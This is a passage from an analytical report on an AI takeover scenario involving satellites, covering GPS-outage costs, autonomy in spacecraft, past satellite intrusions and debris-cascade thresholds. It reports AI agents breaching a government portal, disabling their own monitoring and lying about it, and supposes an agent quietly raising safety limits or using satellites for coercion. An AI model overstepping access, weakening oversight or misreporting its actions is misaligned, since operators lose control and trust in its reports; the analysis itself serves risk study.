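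The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is closing many of those beacons. It is cutting its network of VOR stations, whose signals let an aircraft work out its direction from the station, from about 900 to 589, and had closed 212 by early 2026. The smaller network should still leave any aircraft over the continental United States within 100 nautical miles of an airport where it can land without GPS. That would let everyone land safely, but it would probably not sustain a normal timetable for weeks. The cuts are part of a wider push to save money by retiring equipment that does not use GPS. The Space Review cites this push as a reason for caution in applying British findings to American airports.

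Flytkjær and Sabri put British aviation's losses at only £4 million over seven days. They also found that a spoofing attack near Heathrow might cause the worst trouble on the M25 motorway, where passengers and crew would be stuck in traffic. Norway is more exposed. Johnsen and colleagues estimate a loss of NOK 143 million, or about £10 million, though the country has less than a tenth of the UK's population. RNT Foundation's *Norway's dependence on satellite PNT* (2026) states that Norway has more airports with GPS-only approaches than any other country.

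Ships can still navigate by radar, compass and chart, though crews have less practice at it than they used to. The worst delays would be on land, because the automatic cranes that use satellite positions to find and place containers would stop. In a presentation of the American study, O'Connor and Gallaher (2019) describe some ports stopping at first and then recovering over the month, while a backlog of containers grew. They estimate that port operations would lose $6.7 billion over 30 days, more than a fifth of the national total.

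Even a local attack could be expensive. Flytkjær and Sabri considered what would happen if someone jammed GPS around the Port of Dover for 24 hours. Ferries would slow down, tourists without working satnavs would hold up the roads, and more than 850 lorries would form a queue over 10 km long. The port handles about £334 million of goods a day, which they treat as the upper limit of the loss.

### Trading floors, power lines and tractors

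Stock exchanges use satellite time to prove the order in which trades arrived, which prevents a dealer from seeing a large order and slipping in ahead of it. US rules require automated systems to be within 50 milliseconds of official time, and European rules require 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading. Mobile networks need far greater accuracy, for technical rather than regulatory reasons. An exchange can keep trading with the wrong time, though Lombardi expects that investors would lose some protection against fraud, probably without knowing it. Both national studies put the economic loss at roughly zero.

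Those findings apply to the exchanges. Cash machines, card readers and payment processors form a much larger network, and no one has a complete record of which parts have backup clocks.

Power companies use precise time to find faults. When lightning strikes a transmission line, an electrical pulse travels from the fault towards both ends of the line at nearly the speed of light. Clocks at each end record when it arrives, and the difference between the two times shows where the fault is. With towers 300 metres apart, the clocks have to agree to within a microsecond to identify the right tower. Companies also use synchronised sensors to monitor the whole grid.

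Without GPS, repairs to the power grid would take longer and operators would know less about its state. But much of the grid's equipment is older than GPS and tolerates timing errors of a millisecond or more. An industry task force that Lombardi quotes concluded in 2017 that GPS disruptions make grid operations costlier and slower "but do not kill" them. O'Connor and Gallaher put the loss to electricity companies at only $280 million over 30 days. Automation could make the grid more vulnerable, and Lombardi thinks the companies have been wise to hold off on fully automating it while they depend so heavily on GPS.

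How much a GPS outage would hurt farms depends on the time of year. Many large American farms use GPS to steer tractors and to vary the seed and fertiliser across a field. Farmers can steer by hand, but the work is slower and some modern machines are hard to operate that way. O'Connor and colleagues estimate that an outage of several weeks during planting in April and May could cost more than $15 billion in lost crops. In winter it would cost very little. An intruder who wanted to hurt farmers would therefore have only a short period each year in which to do it, but the damage to that year's harvest would be permanent even if the signal came back.

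### The price of losing GPS

The best-known estimate of what losing GPS would cost the United States, about $1 billion a day, comes from O'Connor and colleagues. They interviewed nearly 200 specialists, estimated how each industry would cope with an unexpected 30-day outage, and put the total loss at $30.3 billion in 2017 prices, or about $45 billion if the outage came during planting season. The Commerce Department chose the 30-day period, and O'Connor and colleagues did not know whether any attack or solar storm could disable GPS for that long. They also assumed that Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou would fail along with GPS.

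The table compares this with the British and Norwegian studies. The last column shows the daily loss as a percentage of the country's economic output around the time of each study. Some losses, such as worse health or wasted leisure time, are not losses of output, so the percentages only indicate scale.

| Country | Length of outage | Total loss | Loss per day | Compared with daily output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
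| United States | 30 days | $30.3 billion | $1.0 billion | About 2% |
| United Kingdom | 7 days | £7.64 billion | £1.09 billion | About 18% |
| Norway | 7 days | NOK 3.4 billion | NOK 0.49 billion | About 3% |

Much of the ninefold difference between the British and American estimates of dependence on satellite navigation comes from what each study counted, so the real difference is probably smaller. Emergency services account for £3.5 billion of the British total, because call handlers would struggle to locate callers and send the nearest ambulance. The American study did not cover them as a sector. Flytkjær and Sabri's British study also counted £1.6 billion for slower journeys by ordinary motorists, including those who never use a satnav but would sit in the same traffic.

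In the American study, recreational boating and fishing account for $3.3 billion of the losses, more than a tenth of the total. A government under threat could tolerate those losses for a month. But the study values a failing phone network by its lost revenue, which leaves out most of the harm to businesses and people who rely on their phones.

The argument that the United States could tolerate losing GPS relies on an estimate that COVID-19 cost the country $9.6 billion a day. Another estimate is nearer $5 billion, which would make a GPS outage a fifth as costly as the pandemic rather than a tenth. But if an outage cut US output by the same share as UK output, it would have cost the United States roughly $11 billion a day in 2021, slightly more than the higher COVID-19 estimate.

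That estimate is probably too high, because drivers would learn routes and buy maps, and dispatchers would go back to asking callers where they were. The American figure is probably too low, because it leaves out emergency services and most ordinary traffic. Several billion dollars a day seems a reasonable guess for the cost of losing satellite navigation entirely. But the pandemic lasted more than a year, and a country can bear a few weeks of losses at that rate.

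Costs would also start immediately. Flytkjær and Sabri estimate that a 24-hour outage would cost £1.42 billion, more than the average daily cost of a week-long outage. Holdover clocks can delay the failure of a phone network, but they can't tell a driver or an ambulance crew where they are.

More recent American estimates add less evidence than they seem to. NextNav (2024), a company seeking radio spectrum for a ground-based alternative to GPS, cites a consultancy's estimate that losing GPS would cost $1.6 billion a day and up to $58.2 billion over 30 days. The 30-day figure roughly equals the earlier planting-season total adjusted for inflation. A paper published by the RNT Foundation proposes $10 billion to $20 billion a day, partly because $1 billion is less than 1.7 percent of US daily output. It extrapolates from an earlier power failure in Texas that affected one state and one sector.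 That is weak evidence for the cost of a satellite failure, which would leave most of the power on.

*Assessing the Economic Impacts of Disruption to Global Positioning System (GPS) Services* (Doma, Bor and Oughton, 2025) notes that researchers still lack good estimates of how costs change with the length of an outage. This is a serious gap for understanding coercion, because the force of a threat depends on how much the next week of an outage would cost.

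All three national studies also leave out defence. Johnsen and colleagues add that the sectors with the largest direct losses may not be the most dangerous to lose. In Norway, the oil industry accounts for more than half of the NOK 3.4 billion, but many more people depend on electricity, payments and communications. Those sectors add little to the total because they have backups, but the total would be far too low if the backups failed.

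### What commercial satellites alone could do

In the takeover scenario, the AI cannot enter military systems such as GPS, so phone masts, cranes and tractors would still receive GPS signals unless the AI interfered with the signals some other way. The $1 billion figure, often used to measure the damage an AI in control of satellites could do, therefore does not fit this scenario.

Most of the losses would be in communication. Ships, aircraft and remote homes would lose internet links, viewers would lose satellite television, and armed forces would lose the communications capacity they rent. Buyers of commercial satellite images would have to rely on government satellites or aircraft.

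On 24 July 2025, Starlink's service failed around the world for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed a failure of the internal software that runs the core network. Thousands of working satellites could not provide service because they all depended on the same ground systems.

Most customers lost internet access for an evening, but the outage was more serious in Ukraine. Robert Brovdi, the commander of the country's drone forces, reported that Starlink was down along the entire front and that units had to carry out missions without a video feed. He called for the army to diversify its communications. The outage shows how quickly a commercial failure can affect a battlefield, but it is little guide to how long an outage could last, because SpaceX was in control throughout and wanted to restore service.

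None of the cost studies estimated the cost of a long outage of this kind. The method O'Connor and colleagues used for phones, which values a service by what customers pay, gives a rough figure. If each of Starlink's 10 million users paid $100 a month, a complete outage would cost about $33 million a day worldwide, or about a thirtieth of the estimate for losing GPS in the United States. The true harm would be greater, because a ship's crew in trouble or a soldier under fire would value the link at far more than its price, but it would still be small compared with a national economy.

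Some navigation depends on commercial satellites. Farmers and offshore crews often need more accuracy than GPS alone provides, so they buy a correction signal, which may come from a commercial satellite. In April 2023, a fault on one Inmarsat communications satellite left farmers in Australia and New Zealand without precise steering for their tractors, although GPS was working normally. The American and European correction services for aircraft also use transmitters on commercial satellites. Losing these transmitters would mainly affect landings in poor weather at airports without other landing equipment.

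Some backups for GPS also use commercial satellites. Lombardi describes a time signal from the 66 satellites of the Iridium phone constellation that is accurate to half a microsecond and much stronger than GPS. It was one of very few sources under American control that could meet critical infrastructure's needs without relying on GPS. An intruder who switched it off would do little harm while GPS worked, but losing it could matter a great deal if a war or a solar storm disrupted GPS at the same time.

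So an AI would have real leverage only if it had access to the navigation systems or its victim depended heavily on satellite communications. Otherwise, it could cause serious trouble for particular industries and armies, but mostly inconvenience for everyone else.

### Places without a substitute

Rich countries are exposed to satellite failures mainly because they have built GPS into so many machines. In poorer and more remote places, which have fewer self-steering tractors and automatic port cranes, losing satellite communications would often matter more than losing GPS.

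A volcanic eruption in January 2022 cut Tonga's only international cable. Until it was repaired about five weeks later, satellites carried nearly all of the country's contact with the rest of the world. An intruder who controlled those satellites could have isolated Tonga almost completely, and the government would have had no quick way to replace them. The same intruder could have done much less if the cable had been working.

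Dependence also varies within a country. Africa's large coastal cities have undersea cables, but mobile operators in remote areas often connect their masts to the rest of the network by satellite. If that link failed, local phones would stop working even if the mast had power and an accurate clock. Where most homes also receive television by satellite, people could lose their phones and their main source of news on the same day. The government in the capital would still be online, but radio might be its only quick way to tell them what had happened.

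## How an autonomous system could come to command spacecraft

The takeover scenario begins with an AI that already commands hundreds or thousands of satellites. People could give an AI that authority, or it could break into the systems that control the satellites. Operators already let software make some decisions in orbit, and the US military is considering letting it make more, but each of these systems has a narrow job.

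| System | What the software decides | What people decide | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink collision avoidance | When to dodge, and how | The risk threshold, the orbits, which satellites to retire | In daily use |
| AI pointing controller on InnoCube, a German research satellite | How hard to drive three small wheels | Where to point, the safety limits, whether to restart after a fault | Tested in orbit |
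| AI for military surveillance and manoeuvres in orbit | Which objects to look at; perhaps how to approach another satellite | The limits, which are still to be set | Some surveillance tools ready, the rest mostly research |
| Golden Dome missile interceptors | Perhaps which interceptor takes which missile | Every shot in peacetime; unsettled for a large attack | Prototypes |

### How a Starlink satellite decides to dodge

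Starlink's collision avoidance starts with tracking data. A US Space Force squadron catalogues objects in orbit and checks for close approaches, and many operators share their satellites' expected paths. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes the company's own tracking system, which uses nearly 30,000 star trackers, the small cameras a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing. The cameras also detect passing objects about 30 million times a day.

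Software turns the sightings into predicted paths, looks for pairs of objects that will pass close to each other, and sends a warning to the satellites concerned. This takes minutes, while the industry usually needs hours. If the chance of a collision is above 3 in 10 million, the Starlink satellite plans and carries out a small burn. Most operators wait until the chance reaches 1 in 10,000, which is more than 300 times higher. Nobody at SpaceX approves the burn, and the satellite normally moves without discussion with the other operator.

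SpaceX gives an example of why it doesn't have people approve each manoeuvre to avoid a collision. In late 2025 a Starlink satellite was due to pass another company's satellite at a safe distance of about 9,000 metres. Five hours beforehand the other satellite changed course without warning, and the expected gap shrank to about 60 metres. The Starlink satellite responded within an hour of the system detecting the change. SpaceX thinks it might not have avoided the other satellite if someone had needed to approve the manoeuvre.

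The number of these decisions is growing quickly. In a report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) counted 207,152 manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May 2026, or more than 1,100 a day. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) gives a total of 148,696 for the previous six months.

In the same six months, the system failed 22 times to reduce the risk as intended. In 19 of those cases, the predictions for the other object were poor or came too late. In the other three, a website that distributes the warnings was down. The satellites can make their own decisions but depend on outsiders for data. SpaceX also complains that some operators submit physically implausible paths. Bad data could make a satellite waste fuel on unnecessary maneuvers, so whoever supplies the data has a little influence over the satellites, though supplying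 bad data would be a poor way to take over a fleet.

Small risks also add up when software acts this often. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics whom Pultarova interviewed, estimates that each manoeuvre leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. At that level of risk, a million manoeuvres would produce one collision on average, even if the software followed its rules every time. Starlink could reach a million by June 2027.

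Other operators are also starting to automate collision avoidance. In an experiment with SpaceX, one of NASA's Starling satellites accepted responsibility for avoiding a Starlink satellite, then planned and made the manoeuvre itself.

None of this requires an AI with goals or much understanding of the world. The software compares the probability of a collision with a threshold SpaceX chose, and it can move the satellite only to avoid one. But it has gotten regulators and SpaceX, the largest satellite operator, used to spacecraft that fire their thrusters without human approval.

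### An AI that pointed a satellite

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg satellite that the University of Würzburg built with the Technical University of Berlin. On 30 October 2025 a neural network turned it to face a chosen direction. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, describe this as the first successful test in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller. (A satellite's attitude is the direction it is facing.)

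InnoCube turns with reaction wheels. When a motor spins a wheel one way, the satellite rotates the other way. Engineers usually write the formula that converts a pointing error into a command for the wheels. The Würzburg team instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation, receives a score for each result, and gradually learns what works. They trained a neural network on the ground and uploaded it as a file of about 105 kilobytes. Once a second, the network received the satellite's orientation and rate of rotation and produced three numbers, one for each wheel.

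In the first test, the satellite took 114 seconds to get within one degree of the target on all three axes and stayed there for the remaining four and a half minutes of recorded data. In later tests, the wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for several seconds, a delay the simulation had not included, but the controller still reached its target once they did.

The network could not change the satellite's orbit, and people chose the target. The team also surrounded it with a "Safety Cage", which limits the speed of the wheels and uses a separate program to monitor the satellite's sensors. If the satellite spins faster than 20 degrees a second on any axis, the program switches off the controller, and the satellite stays idle until an operator resets it. The satellite also never loads a newly uploaded network automatically, in case a faulty file crashes the software.

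The cage works without any knowledge of how the network reaches its decisions, so engineers could put one around a much more capable AI. But operators set the cage's rules by sending commands to the satellite, so it protects much less against someone who can send those commands than against a controller that behaves badly.

### AI in surveillance and orbital warfare

Military planners want software to do more than avoid collisions and point instruments. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has examined how the US Space Force could use AI to track objects in orbit and to fight there. Neural networks can help detect objects faster and decide where each telescope or radar should look next. CSET considers some of these tools mature enough to adopt immediately. A mistake by one of them would give people a wrong picture of what was happening in orbit, which could be serious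 in a crisis, but the tool itself would not move anything.

CSET also explores AI agents that would run on the satellites themselves. These agents could manage an encounter with another satellite, including the manoeuvres to approach it or stay near it, and decide how to use their own satellite's equipment. The satellites would have limited electricity and computing power. CSET recommends that the military buy satellites with upgradable software and enough computing power, but also define the boundaries of autonomy in orbit and set strict tests.

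If the military launches satellites that accept software upgrades, it can extend an AI's authority by uploading more capable software long after anyone reviewed the original design.

### Who would fire Golden Dome's interceptors

The most consequential authority people might give to software in orbit is the authority to fire. The most contentious part of Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, is the space-based interceptor. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes it as a satellite designed to ram a ballistic missile while the missile's engines are still burning.

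No space-based interceptors are in service, and the United States may never buy them. The Space Force has signed 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion, according to Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability*. The companies have to pass four stages: a design with tested components, a prototype, a demonstration in space, and a link to the rest of Golden Dome. *The Challenge of Funding Golden Dome* (Albon, 2026) reports that they had finished the first stage by August 2026. The Pentagon will decide on production only if the interceptors prove effective and affordable. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, was already speaking of them conditionally in May, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*.

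The Pentagon wants to have a first version of the whole Golden Dome system by the summer of 2028 and to finish it in 2035. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) adds that the command system has passed several tests, though the programme has published few details about them. Congress has not settled how to pay for the next year of work.

*Golden Dome Will Protect Homeland, Provide Layered Defense, Leaders Say* (Vergun, 2026) reports from an April congressional hearing that Northern Command, which defends North America, has set up Joint Task Force Gold as Golden Dome's operational arm. This is the nearest thing to an official answer about who would operate the system, but it leaves open which shots would need a person's approval.

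In September Guetlein said the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as the threat accelerates. The reason for automating is lack of time. An interceptor can hit a missile only during the few minutes when the missile's engines are burning, and only if the interceptor's orbit brings it within range. In a large attack, the system would have to match interceptors to hundreds of missiles within seconds and work out which apparent launches were decoys.

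Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but think Guetlein has not answered the hardest question, which is who moves the slider he describes between human control and automation. Someone has to decide that the threat has accelerated, which shots the software may then take alone, and what it should do when a launch looks like debris. An adversary might also learn what moves the slider. Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the programme's contract awards and found money for sensors and interceptors but none for the rules that connect the two.

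One proposed model is Israel's Home Front Command. It can warn the public seconds after a radar detection with no person involved, because officials wrote the rules in advance and have used them in thousands of real launches. The comparison is limited because an interceptor fired by mistake could destroy another country's space rocket, while a false alarm only sends people to a shelter for a few minutes.

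Booz Allen Hamilton is one of the companies developing the interceptors. Its director of AI, Dan Wald, wants to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" (Defense One, 2025). With only seconds available, a supervisor "on the loop" could probably stop the system as a whole but could not judge each shot.

An AI with this authority would gain leverage mainly by choosing which missiles to let through, or by hitting satellites if the design allowed it. The weapon it controlled could not bombard a city. Human owners might gain leverage too. Gopalaswamy and Dant warn that if a single company supplied the decision-making software, it would have leverage over the government.

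### From narrow tasks to a whole fleet

The power to cut off a country's internet access or hold a fleet to ransom lies with the operations centre, not with any of these systems. Staff there write the commands, set the limits and approve new software. An AI that took over that work would have the technical half of command authority over every satellite the centre runs.

*AI cybersecurity* (Kaczmarek, 2025) lists planning missions, scheduling observations and predicting which components will fail among the tasks AI already does in satellite operations. In these jobs the AI gives advice, but an operator who finds that staff nearly always accept it has a good commercial reason to let the AI send the commands as well. An operator could hand over a whole constellation through a series of such steps without any one of them looking like a transfer of control.

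It could also become harder to tell who made a decision. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* argues that when software allocates satellite services, its decisions take effect before any accountable person can reconstruct them. An AI that misused its authority in such a system might go unnoticed for some time.

### What intruders have reached

Intruders have attacked satellite systems for decades, but the public record contains few cases in which they came close to commanding a spacecraft.

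The closest an intruder has come to commanding a satellite is probably the interference with two American Earth-observation satellites, Landsat-7 and Terra, in 2007 and 2008. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described it in its 2011 annual report. Landsat-7 experienced at least 12 minutes of interference in October 2007 and again in July 2008, and its operators discovered the first episode only after the second. Terra experienced at least two minutes in June 2008 and at least nine in October. Both times, the intruder completed every step needed to command Terra but issued no commands. NASA later confirmed two suspicious events and said that nobody had successfully sent a command or captured any data.

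The Commission noted that the techniques resembled ones in Chinese military writings, but it lacked the evidence to name a culprit, and China denied involvement. The public accounts of the episodes are only a few sentences each. If they are accurate, an outsider could briefly have commanded a NASA satellite eighteen years ago, long before AI could have helped.

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders got into the part of Viasat's KA-SAT ground network that manages customers' modems and sent commands that erased data the modems needed to work. Tens of thousands of customers across Europe lost their connections, although the satellite kept working normally. Ukrainian forces were among the network's users, and operators in Germany could no longer monitor 5,800 wind turbines remotely. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack.

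The modems in the Viasat attack executed the commands because they came from the system that was supposed to manage them, much as a satellite would execute valid commands from its own operations centre. However, the attack would have been of little use for coercion, because the attackers could not have restored service in return for a concession. Viasat had to ship nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

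The recent breaches at the European Space Agency (ESA) were even further from reaching a spacecraft. The Secure World Foundation's 2026 survey lists them among the major cyber incidents. In December 2025, ESA acknowledged an intrusion into a small number of servers. These were outside its corporate network, and scientists and engineers used them for unclassified joint work. Neither the survey nor ESA's statement mentions any loss of control over a spacecraft. Stolen technical documents could help a later intruder understand how a mission works, but that intruder would still need a way to send commands.

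### Why it is easier to block the owner than to take control

To command a satellite, an intruder has to produce orders the satellite accepts and get them to an antenna. An intruder who only wants to stop the owner from commanding it can break any one link in the chain from the operations centre to the spacecraft, for example by jamming the radio signal or locking staff out of their computers. *Debris with telemetry*, an opinion article in The Space Review, argues that denying control therefore takes much less skill than hijacking.

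The article's scenario suggests that the difference shrinks if the intruder wants the effect to last. In it, 200 satellites in three constellations suddenly reject all commands to manoeuvre but continue to report their positions. To achieve this, the attacker has to install altered software that the satellites accept as genuine, and anyone who could do that would be close to having control already. Simpler methods, such as jamming or locking out staff, would stop working once the operator found another antenna or restored its computers.

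An AI that only blocked the owner would also gain less, because it could not take pictures, broadcast messages or move the satellites. It might still be able to coerce the owner if it could lift the block when the owner complied. Satellites that can't manoeuvre may also eventually collide. Onboard collision avoidance helps only while the satellites receive warnings, as the three Starlink failures during the website outage showed.

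### Why identical satellites can fail together

A company can run thousands of satellites with a small staff because the satellites are nearly identical and one system sends commands to all of them. The Space Review says the same arrangement would let a single intrusion spread to the whole fleet. If one satellite had a flaw that an attacker could use, the others would probably have it too. The attacker might not need such a flaw, since the control system would distribute a harmful update as efficiently as a useful one. Kaczmarek adds that in constellations whose satellites exchange data and share decisions, a compromised satellite might also affect its neighbours.

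Starlink's worldwide outage in July 2025 was an accidental failure of this kind. Operators can reduce the risk by testing each update on a few satellites first and by keeping the system that distributes software separate from the one that sends daily commands.

To capture 3,000 satellites from 10 to 15 operators, an AI system would have to break into 10 to 15 organisations, each with its own software and procedures, and stay hidden in all of them until it had breached the last. Taking 3,000 satellites from Starlink might require only one break-in. That break-in would be harder, since SpaceX can afford far better security than most satellite companies, and its engineers could concentrate on a single repair.

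### What AI agents now do

AI has made it easier to prepare an attack on a satellite. In *An AI cyberattack could trigger a satellite apocalypse*, the space security engineer Andrzej Olchawa says that understanding a spacecraft's commands once meant studying thousands of pages of technical material. A language model, he says, can now do much of that work for someone who knows nothing about the industry. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft revealed that Fancy Bear, a Russian hacking group, had used language models to research satellite communications. But the security researcher Clémence Poirier knew of no AI-enabled cyberattack on a space system.

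In those examples a person is in charge and the AI assists. AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, and in 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which agents did things the company had not wanted. It had published 19 by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

In June, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

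In October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation but thought the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, in which the agents tried too hard to finish their work.

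The Medicare breach shows that an agent can get into a government system without authorisation, and that months can pass before the victim hears about it. It is weaker evidence that an agent could command a satellite, because a data portal is built to answer requests over the internet, while an intruder into a satellite system would still have to get from the office network to the command system, produce valid commands and reach an antenna while the satellite was overhead. The breach doesn't show that an agent could complete these steps, though one able to reach the command system might manage the rest.

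The monitoring cases matter more for satellites because those agents already had access, and they treated an ordinary instruction as permission to loosen the controls on their own work. An agent in an operations centre might be told to keep as many satellites in service as possible. If a safety limit kept switching satellites off, the agent might raise the limit without reporting the change. It could do this without seeking power. An operator that relied on the agent's own reports could then lose effective control of part of its fleet without knowing it.

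None of the published cases involved a spacecraft, or an agent that made threats or tried to keep the access it had gained. They support the idea that an AI could exceed its authority, but provide little evidence about whether it would then try to coerce anyone.

### Why military satellites are harder to reach

The takeover scenario assumes that the AI cannot enter military systems, which is reasonable if the AI starts outside them. The US military commands its most important satellites from its own antennas, over networks separate from the public internet. It uses government-approved encryption and gives access only to vetted staff. An AI that began on the internet would have to cross into those networks, perhaps by deceiving someone who worked on both. A commercial operator may rent antennas and reach them through a cloud provider, which gives an intruder more places to start.

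Military systems are not completely separate from commercial ones. An attack on a commercial operator can affect armed forces indirectly, as the KA-SAT attack did in Ukraine. Private firms also write much of the military's software. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, more than 2,400 companies have qualified to compete for work under a single missile defence contract. Most will never work on a command link, but the military has to trust the staff and computers of each firm that does.

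These barriers also don't stop an AI that the military itself installs. If the Space Force puts AI agents on its satellites, or lets software choose Golden Dome's targets, the AI will already be inside the protected network. An AI therefore seems more likely to gain command of military satellites through delegation than by breaking in.

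## Whether debris could make orbit a hostage

An AI that commanded a satellite constellation could threaten to wreck the orbits that everyone uses by creating debris. That would be worse than an outage, which usually ends when the operator regains control of the hijacked satellite. Nobody has a practical way to collect thousands of fragments, and each of the larger ones can destroy another satellite. The force of the threat depends mainly on how quickly the debris would spread and how long it would last.

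### How collisions lead to more collisions

In 1978 two NASA scientists, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, described how satellites could create a belt of debris around the Earth. When two satellites collide, they break into fragments, some of which hit other satellites and break them up too. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere slows the fragments until they fall and burn up. The orbit recovers after each accident if drag removes fragments faster than collisions make them. Otherwise, fragments accumulate and cause still more collisions. Engineers call this a debris cascade, or Kessler syndrome.

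A small fragment can do great damage because collisions in low Earth orbit often happen at about 10 km a second. *Collision frequency among non maneuverable objects* (2026) cites the usual test for a catastrophic collision, one that breaks up the whole satellite. The impact must deliver at least 40 joules per gram of the satellite. At 10 km a second, a fragment with 1/1,250 of the satellite's mass carries that much energy, so a piece weighing about half a kilogram could break up a 575 kg Starlink satellite.

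*Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (Lewis and Kessler, 2025) estimates how many fragments from a satellite break-up are heavy enough to destroy a similar satellite. It uses data from four satellites that broke up in orbit and two that engineers smashed in laboratories. The four include Fengyun-1C, which China destroyed in a weapons test in 2007, and the working satellite Iridium-33 and the dead Cosmos-2251, which collided by accident in 2009. The number of these fragments ranged from 25 to 145, and the paper takes 112 as a typical figure.

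Most of the objects in orbit can't move to avoid a fragment. ESA counts about 47,360 tracked objects, of which a third are working satellites. The rest are dead satellites, old rocket stages and debris.

### The runaway threshold

Suppose that one satellite breaks up and its fragments drift slowly down through the orbits below. If they destroy fewer than one further satellite, on average, before drag removes them, the chain dies out. If they destroy more than one, it grows. The number of satellites at which the average is exactly one is the runaway threshold. Kessler and Anz-Meador (2001) derived a formula for it in an earlier paper with the same main title, and Lewis and Kessler kept the formula but updated the numbers:

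N = 4π a³ V₀ ρ C (A/m) ÷ (N₀ W V σ)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of satellites and rocket stages above a given altitude at which a runaway begins | The result |
| a | Distance of that altitude from the centre of the Earth | About 6,900 km for an altitude of 550 km |
| V₀ | Speed of an object in orbit there | About 7.6 km a second |
| ρ | Density of the air there | Falls steeply with height |
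| C | Drag coefficient, which measures how strongly the air slows an object | 2.2 |
| A/m | Average cross-section of the dangerous fragments for each kilogram of their mass | About 0.01 square metres |
| N₀ | Fragments from one break-up that could destroy a similar satellite | 112 |
| W | Correction for slightly oval orbits | 1.1 |
| V | Average speed at which objects meet | 7.5 km a second |
| σ | Target area when a fragment meets a satellite | 18 square metres for the objects in orbit in early 2025 |

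The numerator reflects how fast drag removes fragments, and the denominator reflects how fast fragments hit new targets. Doubling the target area or moving to an altitude where the air is half as dense halves the number of satellites an orbit can hold.

The model also has a lower limit, the unstable threshold. Above it, the number of fragments rises but eventually settles at a higher level, unless the runaway threshold is also crossed, in which case it never settles. The unstable threshold is the runaway threshold multiplied by σ/(σ + kσᵢ), where σᵢ is the target area when two intact objects meet and k is the number of intact objects for each dangerous fragment. With Lewis and Kessler's values for 2025 (σᵢ = 60 square metres, k = 2), it is about 13 percent of the runaway threshold.

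Kessler and Anz-Meador found possible runaway conditions at altitudes of 800 to 970 km and 1,300 to 1,420 km, based on the objects in orbit in 1999. Lewis and Kessler found that by March 2025 the population was at or above the runaway threshold at nearly every altitude between 520 and 1,000 km, and above the unstable threshold from about 420 km upwards. The thresholds had hardly changed since the earlier study, but operators had launched many more satellites.

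A threshold shows whether the number of fragments will grow or shrink if the number of satellites in orbit stays the same. That change can be very slow, so those results do not mean that a runaway is destroying satellites today. The model also assumes that no satellite can dodge other objects, which is hard to reconcile with Starlink's record. *Collision frequency among non maneuverable objects* reports that no Starlink satellite has ever collided with another object.

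### Sixteen constellations, each in an empty sky

Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, accepts that the earlier account was probably too pessimistic and adds manoeuvres to the model. He models each constellation as if nothing else were in orbit. He assumes that satellites work for five years and then steer themselves down into the atmosphere, except for 1 percent that fail and drift. He also assumes that every attempt to avoid a collision succeeds and that avoidance removes 99 percent of the risk.

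Nine of the 16 constellations still exceed at least one threshold. Most of them are planned, and the numbers in brackets are their intended sizes.

| Result | Constellations |
|---|---|
| Above the runaway threshold | Starmind (1,000,000), E-Space (453,963), Starcloud (87,996), Project Sunrise (51,600), Stampede (up to 20,000), Guowang (12,992) |
| Above the unstable threshold only | Starlink Generation 3 (100,000), Eutelsat OneWeb (637), Eutelsat Next (528) |
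| Below both | Starlink Mobile Satellite Service (15,000), Amazon Leo (7,774), TeraWave (5,280), Amazon Leo Direct-to-Device (5,105), Lynk (2,000), Telesat Lightspeed (300), AST SpaceMobile (243) |

Starmind is SpaceX's planned fleet of orbital data centres, which are satellites used mainly for computing, such as running AI models. Lewis first assumed that each satellite would resemble a current Starlink, then tried SpaceX's figures of 3,000 kg and 800 square metres. Starmind exceeded the runaway threshold under both assumptions.

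Other results depend more on Lewis's choices. Starcloud moves into the top row only if its satellites are much bigger than the 50 kg prototype, which seems likely for a data centre. Telesat Lightspeed stays below both thresholds only if its satellites last eight years instead of five, so that fewer have to be launched and brought down. Blue Origin's application for Project Sunrise gave too little detail for a full assessment, so Lewis tested 300 satellites at its highest altitude, 1,800 km, and found that the critical size there was fewer than ten.

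The number of satellites alone is a poor guide to the danger. OneWeb has 637 satellites and exceeds the unstable threshold, partly because it flies at about 1,200 km, where there is little air to remove fragments. Starlink's planned mobile phone service would have more than 20 times as many satellites, and much larger ones, but would stay below both thresholds.

Lewis's assumptions are mostly optimistic for the operators, since real avoidance is imperfect and real constellations share their orbits with one another and with old debris. But other models allow far more satellites. *The Capacity of Low Earth Orbit Computed using Source-sink Modeling* (D'Ambrosio, Lifson and Linares, 2022) estimated that low Earth orbit could hold about 12.6 million. That is the largest population that could stay in a stable balance with its debris if an optimiser distributed the satellites among altitudes. Companies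 choose altitudes to suit their business, so they are unlikely to reach that number. Still, the gap between the two studies is a reason to treat any single critical size as a rough estimate.

### What happens to the critical size when nobody steers

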